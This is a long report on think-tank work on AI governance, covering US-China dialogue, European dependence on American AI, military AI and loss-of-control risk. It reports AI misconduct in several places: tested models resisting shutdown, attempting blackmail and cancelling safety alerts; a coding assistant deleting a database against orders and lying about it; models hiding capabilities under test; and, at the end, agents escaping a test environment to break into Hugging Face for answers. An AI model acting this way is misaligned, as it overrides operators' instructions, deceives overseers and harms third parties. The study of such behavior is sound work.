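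### What can the dialogue take credit for?

Three ideas came up in the dialogue, or from its members, before the two governments acted on them.

| Idea | In or around the dialogue | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| People must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons | Common understanding by spring 2024 | Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 |
| AI-enabled weapons need human oversight or control | Agreed by spring 2024 | Trump-Xi agreement, November 2026, as Bessent described it |
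| Governments need a way to communicate about AI incidents | Xiao proposed one in May 2026 | Channel agreed in September 2026 |

The dates show that the experts were working on the right subjects, but not that they had influence, because other people had the same ideas. The NSCAI recommended human control of nuclear launches in 2021, and the Biden administration committed the United States to it in 2022. Kahl was then the Pentagon's policy chief and had not yet begun leading the delegation, so on this point the dialogue may have adopted an existing American policy rather than inspired it.

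Xi's endorsement was new in 2024. The dialogue could have contributed to it, for instance if Tsinghua's experts told Chinese officials that the Americans were serious and that the principle would require China to give up little. Fu Ying certainly had enough standing for officials to listen to her. But the official talks in Geneva could have had the same effect, and nobody has published a Chinese account of how the decision was made. The participants' influence is also hard to prove because the dialogue was private, which helped them speak freely.

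Some of those involved have claimed more than the evidence supports. Forrest, who had funded the project, told the 2025 audience that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". The glossary came out three months before the Lima statement, but none of its first six terms concerns nuclear command. Kahl said more cautiously that the dialogue had found agreement on the principle and that the presidents had later endorsed it. Meserole saw only "some evidence" that norms could spread from the two teams as he had hoped.

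Hass said that, both as an official and since, he had met sceptics who doubt that people outside government can advance such discussions. Edelman, who has also worked in government, replied that officials don't have time for 100 hours of dialogue or a 50-page study of every question, so they rely on outsiders to explore where policies might overlap. Governments can then use the results or deny any connection with them. He accepted that a Track II dialogue never has more access than an official one, and hoped only that it contributes better ideas than would otherwise be available.

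His reply is a good defense of holding the talks, partly because he claims so little for them. But he doesn't answer the objection that Beijing may let its scholars agree to things it doesn't intend to do. Official commitments matter more for addressing that concern, and Chan, who works at Brookings himself, stressed that talks need a "green light from the top in China".

The incident channel could provide better evidence of the unofficial talks' influence than the nuclear statement has. Its negotiators have to define terms such as "serious loss of control", and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have spent years comparing how the two governments define military AI. If the officials use the teams' method, or invite the people who developed it, the connection would be fairly easy to see.

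## How does the work of European and British institutes differ?

European and British experts write for governments that get most of their AI from American companies and had no part in the incident channel or the nuclear statement, which only Washington and Beijing had to agree on. These experts worry more than their American counterparts about being cut off from American AI, and several of their institutes give more space to law and arms control. The evidence that they have less contact with AI companies is weaker.

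### The eight institutes

- **Chatham House** does much of its AI policy work in its Digital Society Programme. The programme's main recent paper is Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, which the Ford Foundation supported.
- **RUSI**, a charity that relies on grants, contracts and members, focuses on gaining strategic advantage from AI, according to RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and National Security*. Its Cyber and Tech group also studies who gets to use frontier models.
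- **IISS** publishes the journal *Survival*. A paper from IAI, an Italian institute, cites a 2026 *Survival* article by Riccardo Alcaro on how Europe's search for autonomy led to greater dependence.
- **SWP**, in Berlin, gets most of its money from the German government, which it advises. Its research cluster on cybersecurity and digital policy puts out SWP's *WebMonitor Cybersicherheit und Digitalpolitik* (2026), a roughly monthly guide to research on subjects such as US technology policy and satellite internet.
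- **IFRI**, in Paris, covers AI through its work on the geopolitics of technology and has both corporate and public funders.
- **The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR)** has offices in several capitals. Giorgos Verdi, of its European Power programme, wrote a plan for reducing Europe's dependence on American technology.
- **The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies** ran the secretariat of a global commission on military AI, which the Dutch foreign ministry had set up.
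- **SIPRI**, in Stockholm, receives a regular grant from the Swedish government and has a Governance of AI programme. The Canadian and Dutch defense ministries paid for a report by SIPRI (2026) on buying military AI responsibly.

Governments therefore fund much of this advice on how they should behave. The American programs also take public money, but a defense ministry that pays for a report on responsible procurement is funding advice about its own purchases. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but it gives researchers a reason to recommend better procedures rather than fewer weapons.

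### Chatham House plans for a disaster

Wilkinson and colleagues doubted that governments would agree on binding rules for frontier AI until something went badly wrong. The United States and China both want an advantage, and China will not let outsiders inspect its models. International bodies can't enforce rules, governments disagree about basic facts, and companies have far more money than regulators. Wilkinson and colleagues cited a forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. At that rate, the companies would spend £100 million, the AI Safety Institute's initial two-year funding from Britain, in a little over two hours.

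The authors used three earlier crises to work out when a disaster leads to lasting rules.

| Crisis | Damage | Result | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in asset value lost | The Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks | Every major economy suffered, experts understood the cause, and the institutions already existed |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers hit in a day, and a £92 million bill for Britain's health service | Britain centralized its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally | British experts had authority at home, and no international body was in charge |
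| COVID-19 | At least 19 million excess deaths, by one estimate | Separate national policies and few binding commitments | People disputed the origin, distrusted experts and blamed other countries |

They concluded that a crisis is most likely to produce good rules if the harm is obvious, falls on all the major powers, and happens in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. Since nobody can choose the crisis, they recommended preparing the institutions. Governments would draft treaties in advance, in parts that they could match to the emergency, and leave disputes over enforcement for later. AI safety institutes would get a formal role in crises as well as in research. Companies would build "circuit breakers", which stop a model from producing dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which shut it down. They also recommended emergency lines between governments, and the United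 States and China agreed on something similar six months later.

Their model for a ready-made treaty is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits gases used in refrigeration. A draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. But it amended the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that already worked, and no such treaty exists for AI.

The historical evidence for the lessons is also thin. The authors credited WannaCry with helping clarify which cyberattacks are unacceptable, but a UN group had developed the main norms by 2015, two years before the attack. Two of their lessons are also in tension. They concluded from the banking crisis that shared economic disasters offer the best prospects for comprehensive rules, and from WannaCry that narrow technical ones may be easier to coordinate. Both could be true, but then it is hard to know which kind of crisis to prepare for.

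An escaped AI agent would probably meet few of their conditions, making the case closer to COVID-19 than to the bank failures. The agent would come from one company in one country, so other governments could blame that country, and experts might argue about whether the model or its test environment was at fault.

### Verdi's plan to depend less on America

ECFR's *Get over your X* opens with an invented scenario set in November 2026. President Trump gives himself the power to cut foreign users off from American cloud services, AI and military software, and says that some countries "may not be our allies in the future". Washington then holds up chip orders until the European Union (EU) drops its digital rules.

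Verdi supported the scenario with real cases. During negotiations over minerals, American officials threatened to cut off Ukraine's Starlink satellite internet. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions. The problem predates Trump. In its last weeks, the Biden administration limited how many AI chips 18 countries, including some EU members, could import, to keep chips from leaking to China. The affected countries had no way to negotiate an exemption.

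He also measured the dependence:

- Three American companies control 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. European companies' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2025.
- European companies do 1 percent of the world's chip design.
- SpaceX has about 8,000 satellites in its Starlink network. The EU plans 290 for its own system, which won't operate before 2031.

Verdi argued for the "EuroStack", a set of European alternatives in space, chips, cloud computing and AI. He wanted Europe to have "just enough" capability, not to make everything itself. European products would compete with American ones, and governments would use them first for critical work such as defense and public administration. Schools and tourism companies could keep buying American products.

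The plan's restraint makes it more realistic but leaves Europe without a replacement for Nvidia's AI chips. For the next two years, Verdi wanted the EU to concentrate on older, mainstream chips for cars and factories, because that is what European industry buys. This would reduce dependence on China. He estimated that a serious European chip-design industry was five to ten years away. Until then, Europe would depend mainly on Washington choosing not to use its power, which he had argued Europe shouldn't rely on.

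### What the June cut-off did to the argument

A smaller version of Verdi's scenario happened in June 2026, five months before the date in the scenario. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with the Commerce Department's order, and European customers lost access overnight. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reported that approved US government bodies and members of Anthropic's cybersecurity project were the first to get Mythos 5 back.

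IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an argument against seeing this as an attack on Europe. Americans lost the models too, and the government probably used export control because it was the only legal tool available. This explains the motive well, but a European hospital or bank that relied on the model would have lost it regardless.

In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel focused more on who decides on access to models, and by what rules, than on building a European model. Ten days before the cut-off, a presidential order had set up voluntary early government access to new models, but officials would use a classified threshold to decide which models it covered. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but its powers are set out in a published law. Hurel wanted companies and governments to agree on a shared vocabulary for levels of access,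 published criteria for reviews, and time limits. She also warned that developing countries will turn to open Chinese models if American ones seem unreliable. Singapore's national program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

American think tanks know about this problem. The Atlantic Council's commission noted that allies fear being cut off, and Adam Segal warned that AI companies could do this to weaker countries. But American think tanks mostly treat it as a threat to American leadership, while Europeans would be the ones who lose service. In its September annual review, Chatham House (2026) wrote that America's old allies must now consider how to protect themselves from the United States, on trade and possibly even militarily.

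### The Global Commission on military AI

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023, at the first of a series of international summits on the subject. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. Most of the 17 commissioners were academics. They included the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons. Another 31 experts, including SIPRI's Vincent Boulanin, advised them. From July 2024 the commission met in North America, East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe.

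GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) takes its title from the idea that developers should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start, instead of checking for it at the end. It has five core recommendations:

1. Base military AI on ethics and international law, with detailed guidance on which uses are unlawful.
2. Agree "at a legally binding level" that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
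3. Adopt national policies that keep people responsible throughout a system's life, backed by training and rigorous testing.
4. Hold a permanent international dialogue that includes militaries, companies and civil society.
5. Create a network of experts to help countries that know less about the technology.

The nuclear recommendation is weaker than it first appears, because the explanation under it allows "national policy declarations" instead of an international agreement. One government's declaration does not bind the others, and a later government could withdraw it.

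None of the five calls for a ban on autonomous weapons. The commissioners wanted ultimate responsibility for critical decisions to stay with human operators, which is fairly close to what the NSCAI recommended in 2021. A group that included both Russell and Horowitz may not have been able to agree on anything stricter. So Europeans' greater attention to law doesn't always lead them to different advice, and in this case Americans helped write the advice. Brookings also supported the commission's activities or took part in them.

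Governments received the report politely. The Netherlands presented it at a UN side event in October 2025, according to *Responsible by Design* (2025), a notice from the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The Australian Department of Defence (2025) called it a "world-first" report, though one of the department's officers had advised on it. The text that the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs published from the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, "take[s] note" of the report and its recommendations, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without promising to follow it.

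Military practice was moving faster. *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, from the European development-policy institute ECDPM, describes the killing of Iran's supreme leader that same month, which reportedly relied on real-time analysis of his location.

The emphasis on law and arms control is clearest at SIPRI, which lists reports from late 2025 on autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear systems, and the danger that civilian AI could pose to peace. RUSI's stated interest in strategic advantage, by contrast, would fit easily at CNAS. The institutes' work seems to differ more by purpose than by location.

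### Do they have less contact with AI companies?

At CNAS, an Anthropic executive is an adjunct and staff of several AI companies belong to a forum. The European publications show no ties that close, but AI companies do take part in some of the institutes' work. OpenAI and Palantir, for example, took part in a SIPRI expert workshop on bias in military AI. RUSI runs a Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce, which has drawn up a matrix matching levels of model access with the risks and the security controls needed. The aim is to let outside testers examine models safely, which is hard to arrange without the developers.

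Companies were less involved in the Global Commission. The draft went to outside reviewers, and the report's acknowledgments list six governments, the Red Cross, SIPRI and several others for their comments, but no frontier AI company. This may have protected the commission from lobbying, but it also meant that the developers whose models militaries now use did not have to say whether the recommendations were practical.

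On this evidence, companies are more often guests at European institutes than members. A few examples can't show how much private contact the institutes have with companies, and distance from San Francisco may partly explain the pattern.

### Should Europe build AI or restrain it?

Many of the institutes' proposals assume that Europe will be safer with more AI of its own. The strongest statement of this view is *Europe 2031*, a scenario from outside the institutes in which Europe owns little of the technology and gets only limited access to frontier models. By 2030 in the scenario, the leading American AI company is buying up failing European carmakers and turning their plants into robot factories. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), written after the June cut-off, also calls for more European autonomy, though in an open form.

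Europe has only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, gives Europe bargaining power, but the center thought politics would limit how far Europe could use it. Chatham House has looked for cheaper options. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends four, including specializing in a single part of the supply chain.

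Some economists think Europe would be mistaken to try to catch up. Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) argues that Europe would gain most from sound regulation and from adopting the world's best AI. That makes economic sense as long as Europe can keep buying that AI, which seemed a safer assumption when the article came out, four months before the cut-off.

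Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, argued for restraint in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary that gives his own views. He wrote that superintelligence threatens humanity in a way comparable to nuclear war. Contrary to the usual view of sovereignty, he argued that a technology nobody can control would take power away from every state, including the one that built it, so Britain can't protect its independence by building AI while others develop superintelligence. Browne (2026) thought all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban, because none of them would benefit from superintelligence.

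Browne's argument is weak where it assumes that governments see a ban as in their interest. Wilkinson and colleagues described American and Chinese leaders as treating superintelligence as a prize that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Leaders who expect to control superintelligence will not accept that a ban serves them. Browne would have to convince them that they could not count on controlling it before he could persuade them to support a treaty.

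Building AI in Europe and restricting its development partly address different threats. A European cloud service would help if Washington cut off access, but it would not stop an American company from losing control of a model. A ban on superintelligence would help prevent that loss of control but would not protect Europe's access. Europe could build ordinary AI while supporting a limit on the most dangerous kind.

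The two policies conflict once Europe tries to develop frontier AI. Bego (2026) suggested in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* that military spending and the pursuit of sovereign AI could turn the contest between the United States and China into one with many competitors. With each new competitor, one more government would have to agree to any limit, and experiments could go wrong in one more place.

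### What they have written about loss of control

The Chatham House paper from March lists loss of control on its first page as one of three possible triggers for a crisis, alongside financial failure and misuse of autonomous weapons. But it gives few details of how people would regain control, and covers its kill switch in about two sentences. Such a switch may not reach the self-copying agents that worried Ben Hayum and his colleagues at CNAS the same month.

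Preparing for AGI has also attracted some attention. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study by RAND's European arm and several partners, recommended that the EU commission an official report on how to prepare, ideally within six months because AGI "may be near". It proposed that the report's writers present it to Europe's heads of government at a special event.

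When these institutes discuss catastrophe, they more often mean war. In the foreword to the Global Commission's report, Yun warns that races toward AGI and superintelligence are under way, but the safeguard Yun singles out is a limit on AI in nuclear decisions. None of the report's core recommendations deals with a system that its operators can't shut down. Denise Garcia, one of the commissioners, wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation that the gravest risk of military AI lies in nuclear command and control. SIPRI had at least taken up AI agents by February 2026, when it says Boulanin spoke on a panel about their military effects.

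Hurel was wary of too much talk about frontier AI, which she feared draws attention away from basic precautions such as secure logins and protection against phishing. She allowed that some of the concern inside AI companies about catastrophic risk may be genuine, but also described it as a way to raise investors' expectations. Her advice about precautions holds up well even if the danger is an escaped AI agent rather than a criminal, because either can enter a poorly protected network more easily.

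All of these warnings came before the first company disclosures at the end of July, so they described loss of control as a possibility. Chatham House's September review puts the future of global order at the center of the institute's work, with arms control among the subjects. It opens with concerns about an unreliable United States and a stronger China.

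## How seriously did they take catastrophic and loss-of-control risk before July 2026?

Most of the institutes had published something on catastrophic risk before AI companies began disclosing escapes at the end of July 2026. Much less of it dealt with loss of control, and very little asked any country to give something up. Four tests help separate a passing mention from a serious position:

1. Does the author name the risk?
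2. Does the author study it at length?
3. Does the author recommend binding measures, such as laws or treaties?
4. Does the author accept some cost to national competition?

An author who sincerely believes that safety and competition never conflict will fail the fourth test. But officials sometimes have to choose between the two, and advice that ignores the choice won't help them.

### Danzig's warning in 2018

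Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, put loss of control in the subtitle of CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He expected AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems to produce accidents, unintended effects and sabotage, so that the American security establishment would sometimes lose control of what it had created. His use of the term was therefore broader than an AI system that nobody can shut down.

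Danzig argued that technological superiority does not bring security. Better weapons may deter attacks but not accidents, and rivals soon copy new technology, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety. Progress toward superiority would therefore increase the risk of accidents, though he didn't think anyone could reliably estimate by how much.

He expected little help from keeping a human in the loop. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based partly on an interview with him, gives the example of software that blames Russia for a North Korean cyberattack on the American power grid. A person still decides whether to retaliate, but the target is the wrong country. *Machine Failing* (2024) supports his concern about software. It describes an accident at sea as one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China, and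 notes that ships still rely on navigation software like that of the USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017.

Danzig wanted the military to plan for accidents as well as attacks, and to design systems that recover from failure. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents control their own technology, through shared reporting systems, common contingency plans and treaties.

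Danzig reproduced a checklist from Jason Matheny, who then ran IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research office. One question is whether the United States would regret having developed a technology if somebody leaked, stole or copied it. A program manager who answers yes has a reason not to start developing it. This is the closest Danzig came to accepting a competitive disadvantage, since he also recognized why the military wants superiority.

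Officials from IARPA and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spoke at the launch that June, as did a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to CNAS.

### CNAS after ChatGPT

CNAS returned to the subject once companies were selling powerful general-purpose models. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers would train models with about 1,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. He projected that more efficient algorithms would make this equivalent to about a million times GPT-4's compute.

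He also projected how quickly such models would spread. Better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given result every eight or nine months, and chip performance per dollar was doubling every 2.1 years. Together, these rates would cut costs by a factor of 500 to 950 over five years, close to his rounded figure of 1,000. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $100,000 five years later.

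Rules that apply only above a certain amount of compute cover the first dangerous model but not an equally capable one trained cheaply a few years later. Scharre therefore wanted to combine rules on compute with rules on the models themselves, such as export controls on some of them. He wanted governments to start at once, because waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean acting too late.

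That is a clear call for regulation, though mostly to address other dangers. His section on potential harms covers bias, deepfakes, false information, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control.

Three months later Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) to clear up confusion between catastrophic and existential risk. They sorted crises by how well governments can cope. Local authorities can handle an emergency, and regional authorities can handle a disaster. A catastrophe needs the highest level of national response and is unmanageable at first. An existential crisis overwhelms every government and ends in extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. This definition lets officials prepare for catastrophes without first agreeing on whether AI could kill everyone.

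Drexel and Withers then described four sources of danger:

- new capabilities, including ones nobody expected
- technical failures, such as misalignment, loss of control and weakness against deliberate attack
- the use of AI in complex systems, where operators may trust it too much or lose their own skills
- the conditions in which developers work, including competition and poor safety cultures.

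Loss of control is one of 22 issues under these headings. Drexel and Withers judged that AI had not yet significantly changed the catastrophic risks in any one field. They recommended more testing, research into the use of AI in high-risk fields, and plans for accidents abroad, but no binding rules for American developers. They also warned against focusing on worst cases at the expense of a technology the United States needed.

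Their most striking conclusion was that AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China, because its government was hurrying, had handled past crises badly and censored news of accidents. Those are good reasons to worry about how China would respond to an accident, but American companies were building the most capable models, so some of the technical problems on the list were likely to appear in the United States first.

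In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), Egan and colleagues mentioned loss of control as one of several dangers and focused on what the government would need for any of them: early knowledge of what models can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and practiced responses to incidents. They asked for contingency plans, regular crisis exercises with companies, reviews after each incident, and discussions of incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

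The think tanks had good evidence that AI could advance faster than experts forecast. In a survey, most expert virologists expected no AI model to beat a top virology team on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than 43 percent of experts on that test, and by 2025 its o3 model scored higher than 94 percent and matched the leading teams.

Egan and colleagues argued that safety helps competition, and cited nuclear power as a warning. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but together with Chernobyl it helped stop approvals of new American reactors for more than 30 years. They concluded that one serious AI incident could similarly hold back the AI industry. They also noted that Three Mile Island's containment had worked as designed. The public turned against nuclear power anyway, and AI developers had no comparable barrier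 to rely on.

The argument also doesn't settle what to do when a safety measure would slow American companies. Egan and colleagues recommended compulsory testing only if voluntary arrangements failed, and warned that heavy regulation based on speculative risks could restrict American companies but not their foreign rivals. They had already found that companies were not fully keeping their voluntary promises. Google had agreed in 2024 to report on its models' capabilities and outside testing, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing a brief description of the model and more than a month before publishing a fuller safety evaluation.

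CNAS's most detailed work on loss of control came in March 2026, in *Off Target* and the reply to CAISI on AI agents. By then, CNAS had replaced "safety" with "security" in the project's name.

### How an if-then commitment works

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed that developers promise in advance to delay any model with a certain dangerous capability unless certain protections are in place. People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

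A commitment on biological weapons would work roughly like this:

1. **Condition:** the model can guide somebody without training through making a dangerous pathogen.
2. **Test:** before release, biologists measure how much the model helps beginners, and compare the result with a limit set beforehand.
3. **Protections:** the company blocks such requests and secures the model against theft.
4. **Delay:** if the model crosses the limit and the protections are not ready, the company holds it back.

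Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published similar, detailed frameworks by the time Karnofsky wrote, and sixteen companies had announced plans to create them. According to Egan and colleagues, the frameworks had led OpenAI and Anthropic to add protections against biological misuse to their newest models by late 2025.

The fourth step allows for some loss of competitiveness, but only after a model has crossed the limit. Karnofsky otherwise wanted to avoid slowing technology unnecessarily. The discussion in 2024 was mostly about voluntary promises, which a company can rewrite when a rival gets ahead, but a government could turn the same conditions into law.

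Loss of control is harder to write as a condition that triggers a required protection. The condition might be that an agent can copy itself to outside computers, and the protection might be a test environment that independent experts have failed to escape. But a model that recognizes a test may hide what it can do, so it could meet the condition without anyone noticing. Its developers would also need to know what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

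*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deception or misalignment. Models have since done so, or come close, and companies have kept developing AI. The example shows why people should write conditions down before they become inconvenient. It also shows that good conditions are hard to write, because one odd result in an artificial test could trigger one this vague.

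Karnofsky also argued, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), that companies should publish safety practices early and improve them as they go, much as they do with products. This is sensible for testing methods, since a poor first version may still be better than none, but less reassuring for protections that have to work the first time.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) later proposed regulating frontier AI companies as organizations instead of regulating particular models or uses. The requirements would be legally binding, but the proposal took no position on how strict they should be.

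### The Council on Foreign Relations looks to the companies

*Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, published during the 2026 war with Iran, expressed much more alarm than most think-tank writing. Gordon Goldstein, an adjunct fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former technology investor, described a crisis with two parts: AI could help malicious people make weapons, and the models themselves deceived people and tried to "go rogue".

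Goldstein cited tests in which models tried to blackmail someone or blocked a shutdown. In one, an imaginary executive who planned to switch off the AI was trapped in a server room that was losing oxygen, and many of the 16 models tested canceled the safety alerts. He said little about how artificial such scenarios are. The tests show what a model might do under unusual pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

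Goldstein expected Washington to stay deadlocked for years, so he wanted Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to form a coalition with common tests, reporting requirements and security practices. The companies would also pay for an independent research center. He admitted this was a long shot. But he was asking the companies creating the risk to police one another while they competed for customers, and without a law, any of them could leave when the rules became expensive.

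### CSIS and the case for doubt

CSIS published some of the bluntest rejections of existential risk. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* puts AI in a long line of predicted disasters that never came, from the population bomb to peak oil. It takes for granted that such claims are wrong and asks why intelligent people make them. *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* compares fears of an AI takeover to film plots and recommends a high degree of skepticism.

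CSIS's position was broader than these essays, and its podcast later featured two writers of the *International AI Safety Report*. But CSIS left loss of control out of its main announcements about its AI center. The Futures Lab, which already built crisis games, could have made one about an AI system that its operators couldn't stop. The lab's 2025 benchmark on foreign-policy advice dealt with a real danger, but one in which people still make the decision.

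The essayists have a point about failed predictions. Warnings of catastrophe attract attention even when the evidence is thin, and a government that acted on all of them would waste a lot of money. But people sometimes prevent a predicted disaster by acting on the warning, as when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Past false alarms also can't show whether a new alarm is false.

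Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that AI might match or surpass human intelligence and pose extreme risks, but prioritizes more urgent harms because researchers have limited resources. It also cites some evidence that AI progress had slowed.

The argument about resources is the better of the two. People are already losing money to AI scams and facing discrimination from automated decisions, and time spent on speculative dangers is taken away from helping them. But good protections take years to develop, so waiting until a risk is urgent may leave too little time. Some measures, such as testing institutes and incident-reporting systems, can also deal with both a biased hiring program and an agent that ignores its instructions. The evidence of a slowdown has not held up, since AI models have gone on to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

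### A newer institute grades the warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a smaller and newer think tank, published a report devoted to loss of control five months before the disclosures. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The method distinguishes indicators, which are behaviors that might signal trouble, from indications, which are evidence that those behaviors have occurred. The report proposed seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behavior.

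They then graded the overall danger:

| Level | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing the same way |
| 3 | Repeated incidents in real use, or two indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm |
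| 5 | Controls no longer work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level the world had reached, and one of their own cases shows why this is hard to judge. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said the deletion could not be reversed. They saw deception, self-preservation and scheming in the incident, which did measurable harm. That matches most of the description of level 4, but the incident was isolated, which suggests level 2. A warning system needs a clearer rule for combining such evidence.

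The authors also interpreted some cases too broadly. They counted security flaws in AI-written code as a sign that models were pursuing the wrong goal, although human programmers make similar mistakes. If ordinary bugs count as warnings, officials may start to ignore the scale. But officials had lacked a way to discuss loss of control without first deciding whether superintelligence is coming, and the report gives them one.

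One author of this IST work, Steven Kelly, came from the FBI and the National Security Council, much like the former officials at older institutes. But the work also drew on four private discussions with people from frontier AI companies, safety research groups and universities. IST ran crisis exercises too, and its *Responding to the Unknown* describes one held in Washington in April 2025. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that policymakers generally knew little about what loss of control could involve.

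The next table applies the four tests to the main works. It includes Des Browne's guest commentary for RUSI, which called for a ban on superintelligence.

| Work | Names loss of control? | Studies it at length? | Binding measures? | Accepts a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig, 2018 | Yes, in a broad sense | Yes | Treaties and shared controls | Partly |
| Scharre, 2024 | Not in its list of harms | No | Yes, in outline | Unclear |
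| Drexel and Withers, 2024 | Yes | One issue of 22 | No | No |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | Method could cover it | No | Voluntary, but could become law | Yes, if a model crosses a limit |
| Egan and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Briefly | Only as a fallback | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | None proposed yet | Not discussed |
| Withers and co-authors, 2026 | Yes, through misalignment | Yes | Testing and purchasing advice | No |
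| Goldstein, 2026 | Yes | In one article | No | No |
| Browne, 2026 | Yes | In one article | A ban | Yes |

### A danger without an enemy

The IST report also shows how badly loss of control fits the habits of national-security work. The US military defines an indicator as information about an adversary's intentions or capabilities, so Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had to rewrite the definition to cover the behavior of an AI system. Cold War analysts watched for missile launches and troop movements in a hostile country, whereas the first signs of a misaligned AI are more likely to be in the records of an American company trying to build a useful product.

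The usual foreign-policy responses are also poorly suited to loss of control. A government can threaten a rival, bargain with it or spy on it, but none of this works on a model that has learned the wrong goal, and the company that made the model is probably a supplier or even a donor. Analysts could make the danger more familiar by linking it to China. A CNAS commentary (2023) described Beijing's use of AI against the Uyghurs as already a catastrophe. *Catalyzing Crisis* then named China as an especially likely source of AI accidents, and Drexel emphasized the country's poor safety culture again in *Promethean Rivalry*. These concerns were reasonable, but they drew attention away from laboratories that Washington could regulate.

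Some security habits are useful here, especially those for dealing with traitors. Counterintelligence officers know that a disloyal employee may behave perfectly while watched, and they limit what one person can access. Withers and his co-authors similarly advised agencies to test safeguards as if the model were working against its operators.

Organizations also resist bad news about their own technology. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* traces this partly to the US military's "can-do" culture and to program managers who exaggerate what their projects will achieve to win funding. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig said the Pentagon gave too little weight to cyber operations and AI because of its rigid divisions. Think tanks that recruit from the Pentagon and advise it may share some of these blind spots.

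Some officials and researchers saw the danger and accepted it, so neglect is only part of the explanation. The Pentagon's AI strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The Trump administration saw regulation as a threat to American leadership, so researchers who wanted to influence the administration had a reason to present safety as supporting that leadership.

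Binding proposals were nevertheless possible in Washington. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department evaluate AI risks. The bill defined a "loss-of-control scenario" to include cases where an AI system resists oversight or shutdown. Egan and colleagues published their more cautious proposals two months later.

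## How did they respond when AI agents broke out of tests in 2026?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, according to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models, 5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, were responsible. During a cybersecurity test, the models left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. They accessed a limited amount of internal data and some credentials, which Hugging Face revoked.

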